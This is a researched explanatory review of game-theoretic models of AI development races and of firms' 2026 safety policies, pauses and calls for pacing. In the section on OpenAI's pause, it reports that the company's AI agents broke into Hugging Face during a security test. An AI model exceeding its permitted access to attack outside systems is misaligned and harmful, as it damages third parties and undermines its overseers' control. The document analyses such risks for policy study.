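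Whether the delay benefits users and the public depends on how much harm an accident would do. Suppose a safe model is worth another $100 million per period to consumers, and an accident does $200 million of harm in total. Social welfare is then $40 million if both firms release early and $36.8 million if both wait, so the firms are too cautious. Waiting would be better for society if an accident did more than about $208 million of harm.

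The model assumes that a firm can withdraw an unsafe product before it does more damage. This assumption fits a chatbot on a company's own servers, but it fits open-weight models badly, because their makers cannot recall downloaded copies. It does not fit a catastrophe that nobody survives. In the last two cases, early release is a much worse way to learn about danger.

### Mergers

The excess risk has a different cause in each of the three models. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams cut safety because they dislike a rival's success. In Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, firms divide limited resources between safety and speed, and a prize for being first pushes them toward speed. In Choi and colleagues' model, firms release early to win customers they would otherwise share.

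All three papers suggest that a single developer would avoid the risk that rivalry adds. Armstrong and colleagues recommend encouraging teams to merge in most situations, and Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that consolidation can improve welfare in some environments. A merger would end the premature release and the waiting game in Choi and colleagues' examples, although a single firm would still ignore any harm it did not pay for.

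However, a merger that leaves two developers may not help. *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025) models a race in which every developer's technology is in use and the most reckless developer determines the risk for all. Two competitors are the worst case in this model. If two developers are equally strong and one loosens its restrictions to become 10% stronger, its chance of winning rises by 2.4 percentage points. With five equally strong developers, it would gain only 1.6 points for the same added risk of catastrophe.

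In Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' race, by contrast, a firm's carelessness seems to matter mainly if that firm wins, which becomes less likely as rivals join. The effect of a merger therefore depends on whether the danger comes from the first powerful system or from the least careful of many developers. Under the equilibrium condition in Polborn's paper, adding a third player reduces recklessness only if the prize for winning is smaller than the loss from a catastrophe.

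Even where consolidation reduces risk, users would probably pay more and have fewer models. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also consider a publicly funded project that puts safety first. According to the Harris School article, this could offer a safer route to AGI and encourage private firms to be more careful.

### Liability and release rules

Liability can have the most effect in Choi and colleagues' model, where firms bear only part of the harm they cause. For a single firm, the right liability makes its share of the harm equal to its share of the benefits. In the examples, a safe model is worth $100 million to the firm and $100 million to consumers, so the firm should pay half of the $200 million harm, which it already does. In the example of premature release, competition still makes both firms release early, although social welfare is $70 million if they do and $90 million if both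 wait.

Liability of more than about $147 million would make both firms wait. Between $115 million and $147 million, either outcome could occur. But a penalty large enough to offset competition would make a firm without rivals too cautious.

In the models of catastrophe, liability gives developers much less additional reason to be careful. They already suffer from the disaster as much as anyone else, and no court would be left to award damages after an extinction. Liability for smaller accidents could still help if the precautions that prevent them also prevent large ones.

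A rule that delays release until testing is complete would solve the problem in the premature-release example but change nothing in the waiting example, where both firms already wait. If tests are poor and accidents are limited and reversible, a small public trial may be more useful than a longer delay. Choi and colleagues conclude that direct, risk-based regulation, as in the EU's AI Act, may be justified when policymakers cannot do much about first-mover advantages or the similarity of models.

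Release rules come too late if the danger arises while a developer is still building or privately using a system. A minimum safety standard during development could help, even if it requires less than full safety. In the two-team race between A and B, suppose a regulator enforces a safety level of at least 0.3. B's highest possible score falls from 1.2 to 0.9, so A can raise its own safety from 0.4 to 0.7 without losing the lead. The risk falls from 60% to 30%, although A was already above the minimum. With a minimum just above 0.6, A can be completely safe and still lead. The standard works by limiting the team that is behind, so it fails if that team is in a country that does not enforce it.

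### What these models leave out

Most of these models reduce a long race to one decision, but real developers can respond to each other's releases. Such responses do not always make the race safer. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a model of competition between states, finds that when hostility is moderate, a state that is behind uses a risky technology only if it catches up with the leader. A race could therefore be safe for years and become dangerous when the gap closes. Repeated contact may also let developers reward each other for restraint, which is impossible in a model with only one decision.

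Another objection is that safety can make AI more useful. A commenter in *AI arms race*, an online discussion of Armstrong and colleagues' paper, argues that teams have to be safe in at least some respects to be effective in the real world. For example, a coding agent that deletes its customer's files is unsafe, and this also makes it hard to sell.

The results depend heavily on whether safety work also improves performance. In the two-team race, each unit of safety lowers a team's score by one unit. If better performance made up half of that loss, team A could choose a safety level of 0.8 instead of 0.4, and the risk would fall from 60% to 20%. But developers would do the profitable safety work without any rule, so the models apply best to the remaining precautions, such as months of testing for rare dangers that customers will probably never notice.

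Finally, an accident at one company may hurt the whole industry by frightening customers or provoking strict laws. In *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, Martin describes how a series of incidents and warnings in 2026 brought the risks of self-improving AI into public debate. He also thinks the industry's competing incentives could make a slowdown unlikely.

Choi and colleagues' first example shows how both could be true. Suppose any accident costs each firm an extra $50 million, whichever firm caused it. If B waits, A now earns $3 million by releasing early and $22.5 million by waiting, so both firms waiting becomes an equilibrium. But if A expects B to release early, A loses $10 million by releasing too and $23 million by waiting, because waiting does not protect it from an accident caused by B. Both firms releasing early is therefore still an equilibrium.

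## Can rival developers slow down without being forced to?

Two developers can end up racing even though both would prefer that neither did. Whether they can slow down without a regulator depends on what each would do if it expected the other to slow down. In some races, a developer does best by racing whatever its rival does, so a promise to slow down means little unless someone enforces it. In others, each would slow down if the other did, and the main difficulty is convincing each other that they will.

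### Two kinds of race

Suppose two developers can each race to build a superintelligent AI or pause. The first to build a safe one gets a payoff of 10, and its rival gets −10. If the winner loses control of its AI, both get −90. Each is equally likely to win if both race, and both get 0 if both pause. The table shows one developer's average payoff at two levels of risk that the winner loses control.

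| What the developers do | 5% chance of losing control | 20% chance of losing control |
|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 0 | 0 |
| It races, its rival pauses | 5 | −10 |
| Both race | −4.5 | −18 |
| It pauses, its rival races | −14 | −26 |

At 5%, a developer does better by racing whatever its rival does, since 5 is more than 0 and −4.5 is more than −14. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. The price war between two AI providers had the same structure. At 20%, a developer should pause if its rival pauses and race if its rival races. This is called a stag hunt, after a story about hunters who can catch a stag only if they all take part. There are then two equilibria, one where both developers pause and one where both race, and both developers prefer the one where they pause.

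According to the blog post *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, if disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good, a developer whose rival pauses does better to pause too once the risk of disaster exceeds 10%. This threshold does not depend on how bad losing would be, as the post points out, but a worse loss still makes restraint harder, because a developer that pauses risks being the only one. At a 20% risk of disaster, pausing is the better choice if the rival is at least 44% likely to pause too. If losing were three times as bad, the rival would have to be at least 62% likely to pause.

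*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states, one of which leads the other in AI development. In some cases in the model, the leader pauses for fear of catastrophe while the laggard races because it sees a chance to overtake. The model also shows that if a catastrophe would be severe enough, each state pauses whatever the other does.

*Against racing to AGI* (2025) objects that racing makes rivals more likely to race. These games leave out that effect because each developer chooses only once. To include it, a model has to let developers respond to each other.

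### Pacing when progress is visible

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, study two firms that see each other's progress and can change speed at any time, from 0 (a complete pause) to 1 (full speed). A safety threshold, which represents the state of safety research and of the institutions that manage AI, rises at a fixed speed between 0 and 1. There is no danger while the more capable firm is at or below the threshold. When it is above, both firms face a hazard, which is the rate at which a disaster occurs per unit of time, given none has occurred yet. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits. Racing means developing at full speed, and pacing means developing at the same speed as the threshold.

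Suppose that each year of progress at full speed adds 0.3 to the logarithm of a firm's own profit and takes 0.2 from its rival's. If both race, their profits grow at a rate of 0.1 a year. The threshold rises at half of full speed, so if both pace, their profits grow at 0.05. The discount rate is 0.15, and the hazard is the same at any distance above the threshold. Two firms that start level with each other and with the threshold then get, in multiples of their current annual profit,

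pacing for ever: 1 / (0.15 − 0.05) = 10

racing for ever: 1 / (0.15 − 0.1 + hazard).

The two are equal at a hazard of 0.05, which exactly cancels the extra growth from racing.

A second threshold depends on what a firm gains for itself by racing instead of pacing, ignoring the harm to its rival. That gain is half of 0.3, or 0.15, in profit growth. If the hazard is above 0.15, a leading firm would rather pace for a while, even against a rival that never slows down.

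| Hazard above the threshold | Value of racing | Value of pacing | What can be an equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 14.3 | 10 | Racing, but not permanent pacing |
| 0.05 | 10 | 10 | Either |
| 0.10 | 6.7 | 10 | Either |
| 0.15 | 5 | 10 | Either |
| 0.20 | 4 | 10 | Pacing, but not constant racing |

In the low-hazard region, trust and transparency cannot produce permanent pacing, because both firms count only their own lost profits and so prefer to race. A hazard of 0.02 means roughly a one-in-five chance of disaster within a decade of racing, which the public might find intolerable.

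In the middle region, both firms prefer pacing together to racing together, but that preference alone does not make pacing an equilibrium. At a hazard of 0.10, a firm that raced while its rival kept pacing forever would get 20, twice the value of pacing together. It holds back because the rival would notice and start racing too, cutting the value to 6.7. Both firms may still end up racing, because the faster firm alone determines the danger, so a firm that slows down while its rival races loses ground without making anyone safer.

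Restraint also has to begin in time. At a hazard of 0.10, two firms that are level with each other but above the threshold would pause for up to about 3.2 years to let safety work catch up, but would keep racing if it needed longer. A leader that is level with the threshold will pace while its rival catches up only if its lead is less than about 2.7 years of full-speed progress, because a larger lead is too valuable to give up.

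Faster safety work makes pacing easier, because the firms give up less growth by waiting for it. If the threshold rose at 0.8 of full speed instead of 0.5, the two cut-offs would fall from 0.05 and 0.15 to 0.02 and 0.06, and constant racing would no longer be an equilibrium at a hazard of 0.10. But if the hazard grows in proportion to the distance above the threshold, racing can remain an equilibrium no matter how close safety work comes to full speed.

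An arrangement that suits both firms can also leave the public at risk. Fudenberg and Koh prove that, under certain conditions, there is another equilibrium in which the firms take turns at risky development and both gain more than they would from pacing. The numbers here meet those conditions for hazards from 0.05 to just below 0.15.

### When progress is hidden

A company's best internal model can be well ahead of the one it sells. Fudenberg and Koh extend their model so that rivals see a firm's progress only after a fixed lag. A firm can then race in secret, and by the time its rival responds, the firm has a lead it will never lose.

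At a hazard of 0.10, secretly racing becomes worthwhile when the lag exceeds about 5.75 years, which is a long time to keep a model secret. That threshold falls to about one year at a hazard of 0.06 and to zero at 0.05. Above 0.15, developers can sustain pacing at any lag. Joint racing is an equilibrium at every lag and hazard.

The calculation may understate the risk of secrecy, because in this version a hidden model creates no profit or danger until it is released. A company that used a secret model to speed up its research could extend its lead, and the danger could arise before anyone outside the company knew about it. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that companies would benefit from committing to reveal internal progress, for example by letting an outside evaluator such as METR monitor their research from inside the company.

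Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, asks when inspection is worth its cost. Two countries each get a payoff of 2.5 if both pause and 1.0 if both race. If one secretly advances while the other waits, it gets 3.2 and the other gets 0.6. This is a prisoner's dilemma, so without inspection both race. If inspectors catch a cheat in time, the other country restarts its own programme and the cheat gets only 1.0. A 32% chance of being caught in time lowers the average payoff from cheating to 2.5, the same as from complying.

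At the start of a pause, that much inspection costs each country 0.86, less than the 1.5 that each gains from restraint. But computing power keeps growing during the pause, so a country that cheats could catch up with the paused leader faster. In Gan's example, catching up takes 12 months at the start and 5.7 months after two years. This leaves inspectors less time to detect cheating, and after 18.9 months the necessary inspection costs more than restraint is worth. Halving the cost of inspection would extend this limit to 31.8 months, while doubling it would rule out an agreement from the start.

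These payoffs are illustrative and are based on the assumption that any overtaking during the pause is decisive. If the decisive step were instead reaching the most advanced system first, a secret advance by the weaker country would not be decisive in Gan's calibration, because the leader would still reach that system first after restarting.

### When stopping is permanent

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, study two firms that each advance at full speed until they stop for good. In their model, only pushing the frontier forward creates danger, so the danger ends once both firms have stopped. The firms then keep earning profits from what they have built.

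If each firm sees at once when the other stops, neither will go past the point where continuing adds less to its profit than the hazard takes away, even if its rival stands still. A firm can stop there because it knows that its rival will see this and stop too.

Visibility ends the race but does not make it safe. In one of the paper's examples, an extra year of progress adds to a firm's profit at a rate of 0.8 when the two firms are level. The hazard of disaster starts at 0.2 a year and grows at a rate of 0.4, so it reaches 0.8 after about 3.5 years. The firms stop no later than that, when the total chance of disaster has reached 78%. A developer whose rival never started would stop after 1.9 years, with a total chance of 44%.

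Even this limit can disappear if firms are slow to learn that a rival has stopped. With the profit effects and discount rate from the pacing example and a constant hazard of 0.4, both firms would stop at once if the news were immediate. Racing until disaster is also an equilibrium, but only if the news takes more than 6.7 years on average to reach the rival. A firm that stopped first would then spend too long losing ground to its rival while still at risk of disaster.

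The effect of faster news is more complicated when each firm thinks its rival may never stop. In an example with an extreme hazard of 1 a year, each firm gives its rival only an 8% chance of being willing to stop.

| Average time for news of a stop to arrive | What can happen |
|---|---|
| More than about 2.3 years | Willing firms may stop together or race for ever |
| Between about 7 months and 2.3 years | Both firms race for ever |
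| Less than about 7 months | Stopping first can pay, so two willing firms no longer always race for ever |

In the middle row, news arrives fast enough that each firm would rather keep racing until it has proof that the other has stopped, but too slowly for either to risk stopping first. For the bottom row, the paper proves only an upper limit on the chance that two willing firms race for ever. That limit is close to 100% when news takes 7 months, and still about 30% when news is immediate.

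The limit also depends on stops being permanent. If firms could restart, Fudenberg and Koh expect that threats to resume could sustain a race beyond the limit or support an earlier stop. Companies can usually restart a paused project, so the model best fits stops that are hard to undo, such as dismantling a data centre.

The results change again if the danger remains after firms stop, as it might with models already in circulation. The restraint on a firm is then the rate at which the hazard is rising, divided by the sum of the discount rate and the current hazard. With a discount rate of 0.1 and a hazard rising by 0.02 a year, this ratio is 0.10 when the hazard is 0.1, but only 0.05 when the hazard is 0.3. A firm that already faces a high risk has less future profit to protect, so it has less reason to stop.

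### The prize and the shared risk

A developer may race because it wants to lead the market, or because much of the harm from a disaster would fall on others. Gan (2026) tries to separate these two reasons in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*. The paper's model covers a "takeoff period", which begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each of three developers chooses what share of its computing power to use for making its AI more capable. A fixed 5% goes to safety research, and the rest goes to customers. Slower development gives safety knowledge more time to build up, but it also lengthens exposure to each AI model.

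Each developer slows down until another month of delay would remove too little hazard to be worth it. Arriving a month sooner is worth 2.75% to a racing developer, with 0.25 points from getting its returns earlier and 2.5 from a better chance of winning the market. The developer counts only a third of the hazard that its speed adds, because the other two developers bear the rest. So it will accept another month of delay only if that month lowers the total hazard by at least three times 2.75%, or about 8.3%. A common rule that maximised the developers' joint payoff would require only 0.25%, because it would count the whole hazard and leave out the 2.5 points, which one developer gains at the others' expense.

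| What drives the developers' choice | Hazard reduction needed per month of delay | Computing power for capability research | Takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The contest and uncounted hazard | 8.3% | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| The contest only | 2.75% | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% |
| Uncounted hazard only | 0.75% | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Neither (common rule) | 0.25% | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

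The contest's share of the excess risk depends on which cause Gan removes first. Removing the contest first lowers the risk from 75% to 12%, which closes 91% of the gap between 75% and the 6% risk under the common rule. If each developer already counts all the hazard of its own research, removing the contest lowers the risk only from 33% to 6%, or 39% of the gap. The two shares average 65%. The order matters because the causes multiply each other. When a developer counts only a third of the hazard, every gain from speed, including the gain from winning, weighs three times as much.

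A rule that cut research to 0.06% of computing power would be hard to impose. If a common rule could delay the end of takeoff by at most 12 months, the best possible result would be a 30-month period and a 47% chance of catastrophe.

If only one of the three developers cuts its research to 0.06%, the other two slow from 50% to just 35%. The risk falls to 57%, which achieves about 27% of the reduction that the same limit would achieve if it bound all three. If all three did slow to 0.06%, each would gain by speeding up again, so Gan concludes that a voluntary pledge on speed would not hold.

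Requiring more safety work does not remove the incentive to race. If all three developers devoted 25% of their computing power to safety, they would put the rest into capability research, and the risk would be 54%. If they devoted the same share to safety but also followed a common rule on speed, the risk would be 4%. Gan therefore expects that safety audits like those in the September 2026 White House accord will not change the pace of the race.

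Full open publication would slow the race to the pace of the common rule. If every developer published its capability findings immediately, all three would advance together. One developer's extra research would bring everyone's arrival forward a little and raise the hazard for everyone in the same proportion, so the developer would weigh earlier arrival against added hazard as a common rule does.

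The result holds only if developers publish all their research immediately. If they delayed publication or kept some findings private, part of the contest would return. Publishing the weights of a finished AI model, as open-model companies do, is not enough, because the company may already be working on the next one in private. The analysis also leaves out foreign rivals, who could read the same findings.

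### How far to trust the calibration

Gan's numbers describe a scenario and are not estimates. The 18 months and the 75% come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25%, the contest explains 69% of the gap when Gan removes it before the uncounted hazard, 20% when Gan removes it after, and 44% on average. In that case, the uncounted hazard matters slightly more on average than the contest.

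Gan also bases the strength of the contest on an assumption rather than a measurement. The paper assumes that racing developers use 50% of their computing power for capability research, then chooses the contest strength that makes this an equilibrium. The large role of the contest partly reflects that assumption.

For some inputs, no contest strength works:

- a takeoff period shorter than about 13 months
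- a chance of catastrophe at full speed below about 11.8%
- a chance above about 49% in the example that Gan uses to set how much a 12-month pause helps
- more than about 79% of the hazard coming from having powerful models rather than from training new ones

Developers could still race even when the fit fails. If Gan keeps the original contest strength, a 9-month or 12-month takeoff leads them to spend 95% on capability research, the most the model allows. A short takeoff concentrates the same danger in fewer months, so rushing avoids more exposure to it. When the chance of catastrophe is below 11.8%, impatience and uncounted hazard are enough to make developers spend more than 50% on capability research without any contest. That range may matter because Gan cites surveys in which AI researchers' median estimates are 5% to 10%, although these are not estimates for a full-speed takeoff.

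### Transparency, common rules and the number of developers

In the one-shot races, learning a rival's position could raise the risk, because developers who found they were close could respond only by cutting safety. When developers can respond over time, seeing what rivals do usually helps, because they can react to a broken promise. In Gan's model, developers choose one research share and keep it, so seeing each other's speed would not restrain them. They slow down only if publication removes the prize for being ahead.

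These results support different policies. An outside evaluator can report how far a company has got without revealing its research, which lets rivals respond but leaves the reward for leading in place. Publishing the research removes much of that reward, but it also gives dangerous knowledge to people who have made no commitments. Evaluation seems the safer place to start, particularly if some capable developers are outside the agreement.

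The papers also differ on what a common rule must do. In Fudenberg and Koh's middle region, firms mainly need a rule to be confident that the other will pace, after which neither gains by leaving as long as progress is visible. In their low-hazard region and in Gan's model, the rule must restrain developers who would gain by breaking it. Gan's result depends partly on fixed research shares, which prevent developers from punishing a broken pledge. Real companies can change course within months, so a pledge may be more stable than Gan's model implies if others can see whether a company keeps it.

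An agreement to slow down also raises questions under competition law. Gan suggests distinguishing standards for safety and research speed from agreements on prices or output, but does not claim that an exemption would be harmless.

In the main version of Gan's model, restraint gets harder as the number of developers grows. Two developers spend 11% of their computing power on capability research and face a 53% risk. The risk rises to 75% with three developers and 81% with four or five. This version holds the industry's total hazard fixed for a given speed. If each new developer adds its own hazard instead, each may slow down as the number grows, but the total risk still rises in the cases Gan calculates, from one developer to five. *Racing to Ruin* is more hopeful, because its limit on the race applies to any number of firms if each sees immediately when another stops.

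A pact between the leaders may not last if another developer stays outside it. Suppose two leaders slow to half speed while a third developer, three months behind, keeps racing. If it can match the leaders' full speed, it will draw level in six months, and from then on the danger will depend on it alone. Catching up would take longer if the third developer relies on copying the leaders. In Gan's paper on countries, a follower six months behind gets 81% of its initial progress from the leader's advances, so it needs 12 months to catch a leader that has stopped completely.

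## What do experiments and company conduct show about racing?

The theory of mutual restraint assumes that developers watch their rivals and adjust. Researchers have recently put people and language models into a simplified race to test whether the participants do this. Evidence about real companies comes from their safety policies, some of which now mention rivals, and from their decisions in the second half of 2026.

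### People in a simplified race

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, recruited 471 people online, of whom 340 finished. Each played a company racing against one other person's company. In every round, both players chose at the same time between Safe development, which moved them forward one step, and Unsafe development, which moved them one and a half. The race lasted at least five rounds and, from the fifth on, had a 20% chance of ending after each round, so the average length was nine rounds.

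A Safe choice earned 1.0 point if the rival also chose Safe and 0.6 if the rival chose Unsafe. An Unsafe choice earned 2.4 points against Safe and 2.0 against Unsafe, so it earned 1.4 points more than Safe in every round, whatever the rival did. The player ahead at the end won another 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split them.

But each Unsafe choice also raised the risk of a setback that would wipe out everything the player had earned in the race. The risk was the fraction of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. With a 60% maximum, three Unsafe choices in nine rounds meant a 20% risk. Only players who won or tied could suffer a setback.

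The table shows a player's average earnings in a nine-round race, calculated from these rules.

| Choices over nine rounds | 10% maximum | 60% maximum | 90% maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both always Safe | 59 | 59 | 59 |
| Player Unsafe once, rival always Safe | 109 | 103 | 99 |
| Player always Unsafe, rival always Safe | 109 | 49 | 12 |
| Both always Unsafe | 61 | 27 | 7 |
| Player always Safe, rival always Unsafe | 5 | 5 | 5 |

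The extra 1.4 points per round matter much less than the prize. A single Unsafe choice wins the race against a rival who never makes one, even in the 90% group. In the 60% and 90% groups, two players who always choose Unsafe do far worse than two who never do. In the 10% group they do slightly better, so there is hardly any dilemma.

Fernández Domingos and Han found that people did not play more safely with a 90% maximum than with a 60% one, contrary to the prediction the pair made before collecting data. After the first round, 56% of choices were Unsafe in both groups, and the standardised difference was only 0.03. People's appetite for risk in a separate gambling task did not predict their choices either.

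The researchers added the 10% group later. In that group, 64% of choices were Unsafe, about a third of a standard deviation more than in the other groups. This is weak evidence that people respond to risk, because the groups also differed in other ways. For example, South Africans made up 69% of the 10% group but 23% of the 60% group.

People seemed to respond more to their rivals. In one analysis, the odds of choosing Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high after the rival did, roughly like going from a 50% to a 70% chance. Part of this probably reflects pairs in which both players liked Unsafe from the start. For someone who had just chosen Safe, a rival's Unsafe choice raised the odds of switching to Unsafe 1.9-fold in the main analysis, but only 1.3-fold in another that gave each pair its own starting tendency to choose Unsafe. The smaller effect was not quite statistically significant.

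The evidence for the claim in the paper's title is weaker. In the simplest analysis that included position, players who were ahead chose Unsafe slightly more often, not less. A one-step lead significantly lowered the odds of choosing Unsafe only in the most detailed analysis, by about a quarter when both players had just chosen Safe. Fernández Domingos and Han looked for these patterns after their original predictions had failed, and they warn against interpreting them as cause and effect.

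The rules may also explain some of the risk-taking by players who had fallen behind. Suppose the maximum risk is 90% and the rival always chooses Unsafe. A player who also always chooses Unsafe will tie and earn 7 points on average. A player who chooses Safe once will lose the race but keep 16.6 points for certain, because losers face no setback. A player who can no longer win can therefore choose Unsafe without risking a setback, whereas a real developer that is behind can still cause an accident.

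### Language models in the same race

In *Humans Are More Diverse* (August 2026), Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues had seven language models play the two-player race. Over the first five rounds, people chose Unsafe 56% of the time. GPT-5-nano did so 17% of the time, Claude Sonnet 5 22%, Claude Opus 5 33% and GPT-5.4-nano 54%. The three Gemini models ranged from 73% to 83%.

Most of the models also varied much less than people. A clustering method sorted the sequences of moves into eleven common patterns, and all eleven occurred among the human players. All of Claude Opus 5's games fell into two of them, both starting with mutual safety, and 95% of GPT-5-nano's fell into three. GPT-5.4-nano was the exception. Its average was close to the human one, but about half of its games fitted no common pattern, so it did not play like a typical person.

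The models also responded to different things. The rival's last move best predicted what people and Claude Sonnet 5 did next. The gap between the players best predicted GPT-5-nano's next move, and the maximum risk best predicted the next moves of two Gemini models. In races with three to five players, GPT-5-nano took more risks when it was behind, as the human study suggests. But when its instructions described an executive with a strong appetite for risk, it took more risks when it was ahead. Adding players did not consistently make the models more or less careful.

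Some models probably did not understand the game. Pham and colleagues tested an older and smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, which recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but could work out the new state of the race after a move only 22% of the time. When they showed it the immediate consequences of each choice, it chose Unsafe more often, 61% of the time instead of 52%. They did not run this test on the seven models in the main comparison, which may understand the game better.

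Neither study can show how much competition adds to risk-taking, because every player had a rival. A setback also hurt only the player who suffered it, whereas most of the theory centres on harm to others. Companies differ from one person with £2 at stake, because their staff can resign, their customers can leave, and their executives can negotiate with rivals. We can learn even less about the companies from their models' choices, since Claude's caution in a game is no evidence that Anthropic is cautious.

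### What company policies say about rivals

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets out the safeguards that the company's most dangerous models need. Since April 2025, it has allowed OpenAI to lower its requirements for a dangerous capability if another developer releases a model with that capability and without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

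OpenAI's stated reason is that a rival's careless release raises the risk for everyone and limits what OpenAI's own safeguards can achieve. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause. The conditions prevent OpenAI from making its safeguards weaker than a rival's, but they let it weaken them almost to the rival's level. Suppose safeguards were scored out of 100, and OpenAI stood at 80 when a rival released a similar model at 40. OpenAI could drop to 41, and then to 21 if the rival fell to 20. The condition about overall risk might stop it sooner, but that condition becomes easier to meet as the rival's model becomes more dangerous, because weakening a safeguard adds less harm when criminals can already use a more dangerous model.

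Less conspicuously, the framework also lets OpenAI's safety advisers consider the baseline risk from other companies' models, among other factors, when they decide whether a model's safeguards are sufficient. It attaches none of the clause's conditions to this factor.

Anthropic changed its policy more fundamentally. Its original 2023 *Responsible Scaling Policy*, as PC Gamer quotes it, required the company to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety procedures could not keep up. That promise did not depend on what rivals did. In February 2026, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) replaced it with plans for the company, separate recommendations for the whole industry, and an appendix of commitments that depend on competitors. The table gives these commitments as they stand in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which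 took effect in July.

| What Anthropic knows about its rivals | What it promises |
|---|---|
| None is close to building a comparable model | Delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead |
| All with comparable models can argue strongly that the risk is contained | Match or exceed their safety, delaying if necessary |
| One has a better safeguard that would cost Anthropic no more to adopt | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

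The first two promises cover only "highly capable" models, roughly those that could replace all of Anthropic's researchers and engineers or dramatically speed up AI progress. None of the three requires a delay when the race is close and one rival is careless, which is when Armstrong and colleagues' model predicts the greatest danger. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases too, but does not commit to it. It also admits that it often won't know enough about its rivals to tell which case applies.

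Anthropic gives competition as a main reason for the change. It argues that if one developer paused while the others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. Firstpost reports that the company cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation, and Semafor quotes an executive's remark that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". This is the most direct evidence that rivalry has weakened a written safety promise. But Anthropic also says the situation it fears has not yet arisen, so it changed the policy in anticipation.

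Other explanations are possible. A pause would cost Anthropic revenue, and a company may find it easier to blame its competitors than to mention its own costs. The policy had also proved hard to write. Since 2024, Anthropic had been replacing fixed tests and lists of safeguards, which it found too rigid, with more general requirements. This explains why Anthropic dropped the lists, but the company could have rewritten them and kept the unconditional promise to pause.

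### A pause at OpenAI

Six months later, OpenAI slowed down while its rivals did not. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published by OpenAI on 18 August, describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, a late stage of training, on the latest models the company intended to release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run remained on hold. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had never before paused development over safety.

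OpenAI gave two main reasons. Its AI agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a security test in July, and it had found early evidence that an unreleased model, Astra, might have reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability. At that level, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards during development as well as before release. The company said the new security work had been very costly and caused delays, and that monitoring alone used about 20% as much computing power as the activity it covered.

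New evidence about risk is a convincing explanation for the pause, because it came within weeks of the break-in and OpenAI bore the cost. However, a company whose agents attack outsiders from its own computers also faces lawsuits, lost customers and damage to its own systems. The case therefore shows that a developer will slow down for dangers that would harm it, but it is much weaker evidence about dangers that would fall mostly on others. The slowdown was also limited, and eWeek's *OpenAI Slows AI Development After Hugging Face Breach* points out that it was not a freeze.

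### The calls for pacing

Employees of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and other laboratories had raised the idea first. In late July they signed a letter called "Pacing the Frontier", which argued that society may need "the option to buy time" to deal with emerging risks (quoted in Reece, 2026). Early in September, OpenAI disclosed that AI agents were doing 3.1 days of work for every day its researchers worked (Fortune, 2026). A few days later Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, left the industry and accused the two companies of "gambling with our lives" (The Times of Israel, *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*).

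On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for developers to slow the growth of AI capabilities so that safety work could keep up. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, says that AI had been advancing extremely fast since about the summer, and that commercial incentives can worsen its risks. Within nine hours, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had all expressed support. Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, also reports Amodei's view that companies in democracies should not slow down by more than their lead over China.

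Critics suspected other motives. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that the race is dangerous but notes that Anthropic was winning it and preparing to go public. If everyone slows down equally, the leader stays in front. Such motives could explain Amodei's position, but not why three competitors endorsed it within a day.

Politics explains that better. The midterm elections were 51 days away, members of Congress were demanding action on AI, and Senator Bernie Sanders wanted to ban the most advanced systems. Berkowitz suggests that putting safety first may have been the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown on terms it did not choose. David Sacks, a former Trump administration official, challenged OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, their appeal was either a bid to shape regulation in their favour or an election-season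 stunt.

Sacks's test is fair if the race is a stag hunt, but not if it is a prisoner's dilemma, where even a sincere company would keep racing. A company also gives up nothing by endorsing a slowdown, so the statements are weaker evidence than OpenAI's pause in August. Altman said that OpenAI would not sell shares to the public in 2026, because it had too much safety work to do. OpenAI gave up more by that decision than by endorsing a slowdown, but it was losing ground to Anthropic and may have had other reasons to wait.

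### The accord and what followed

ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026) reported that disagreement over a coordinated slowdown emerged within days. OpenAI and Anthropic still went ahead with their 22 September releases. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence followed on 29 September. It set no speed limits or penalties, and Gan expects its safety audits to leave the pace of the race unchanged.

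The September releases don't prove that the executives were insincere, since the companies had probably done most of the work on those models before the calls for pacing. The accord's terms don't clearly show the companies' motives either. A voluntary agreement can help developers who would slow down if they trusted each other to do the same, but it would also suit companies that mainly wanted to prevent stricter laws.

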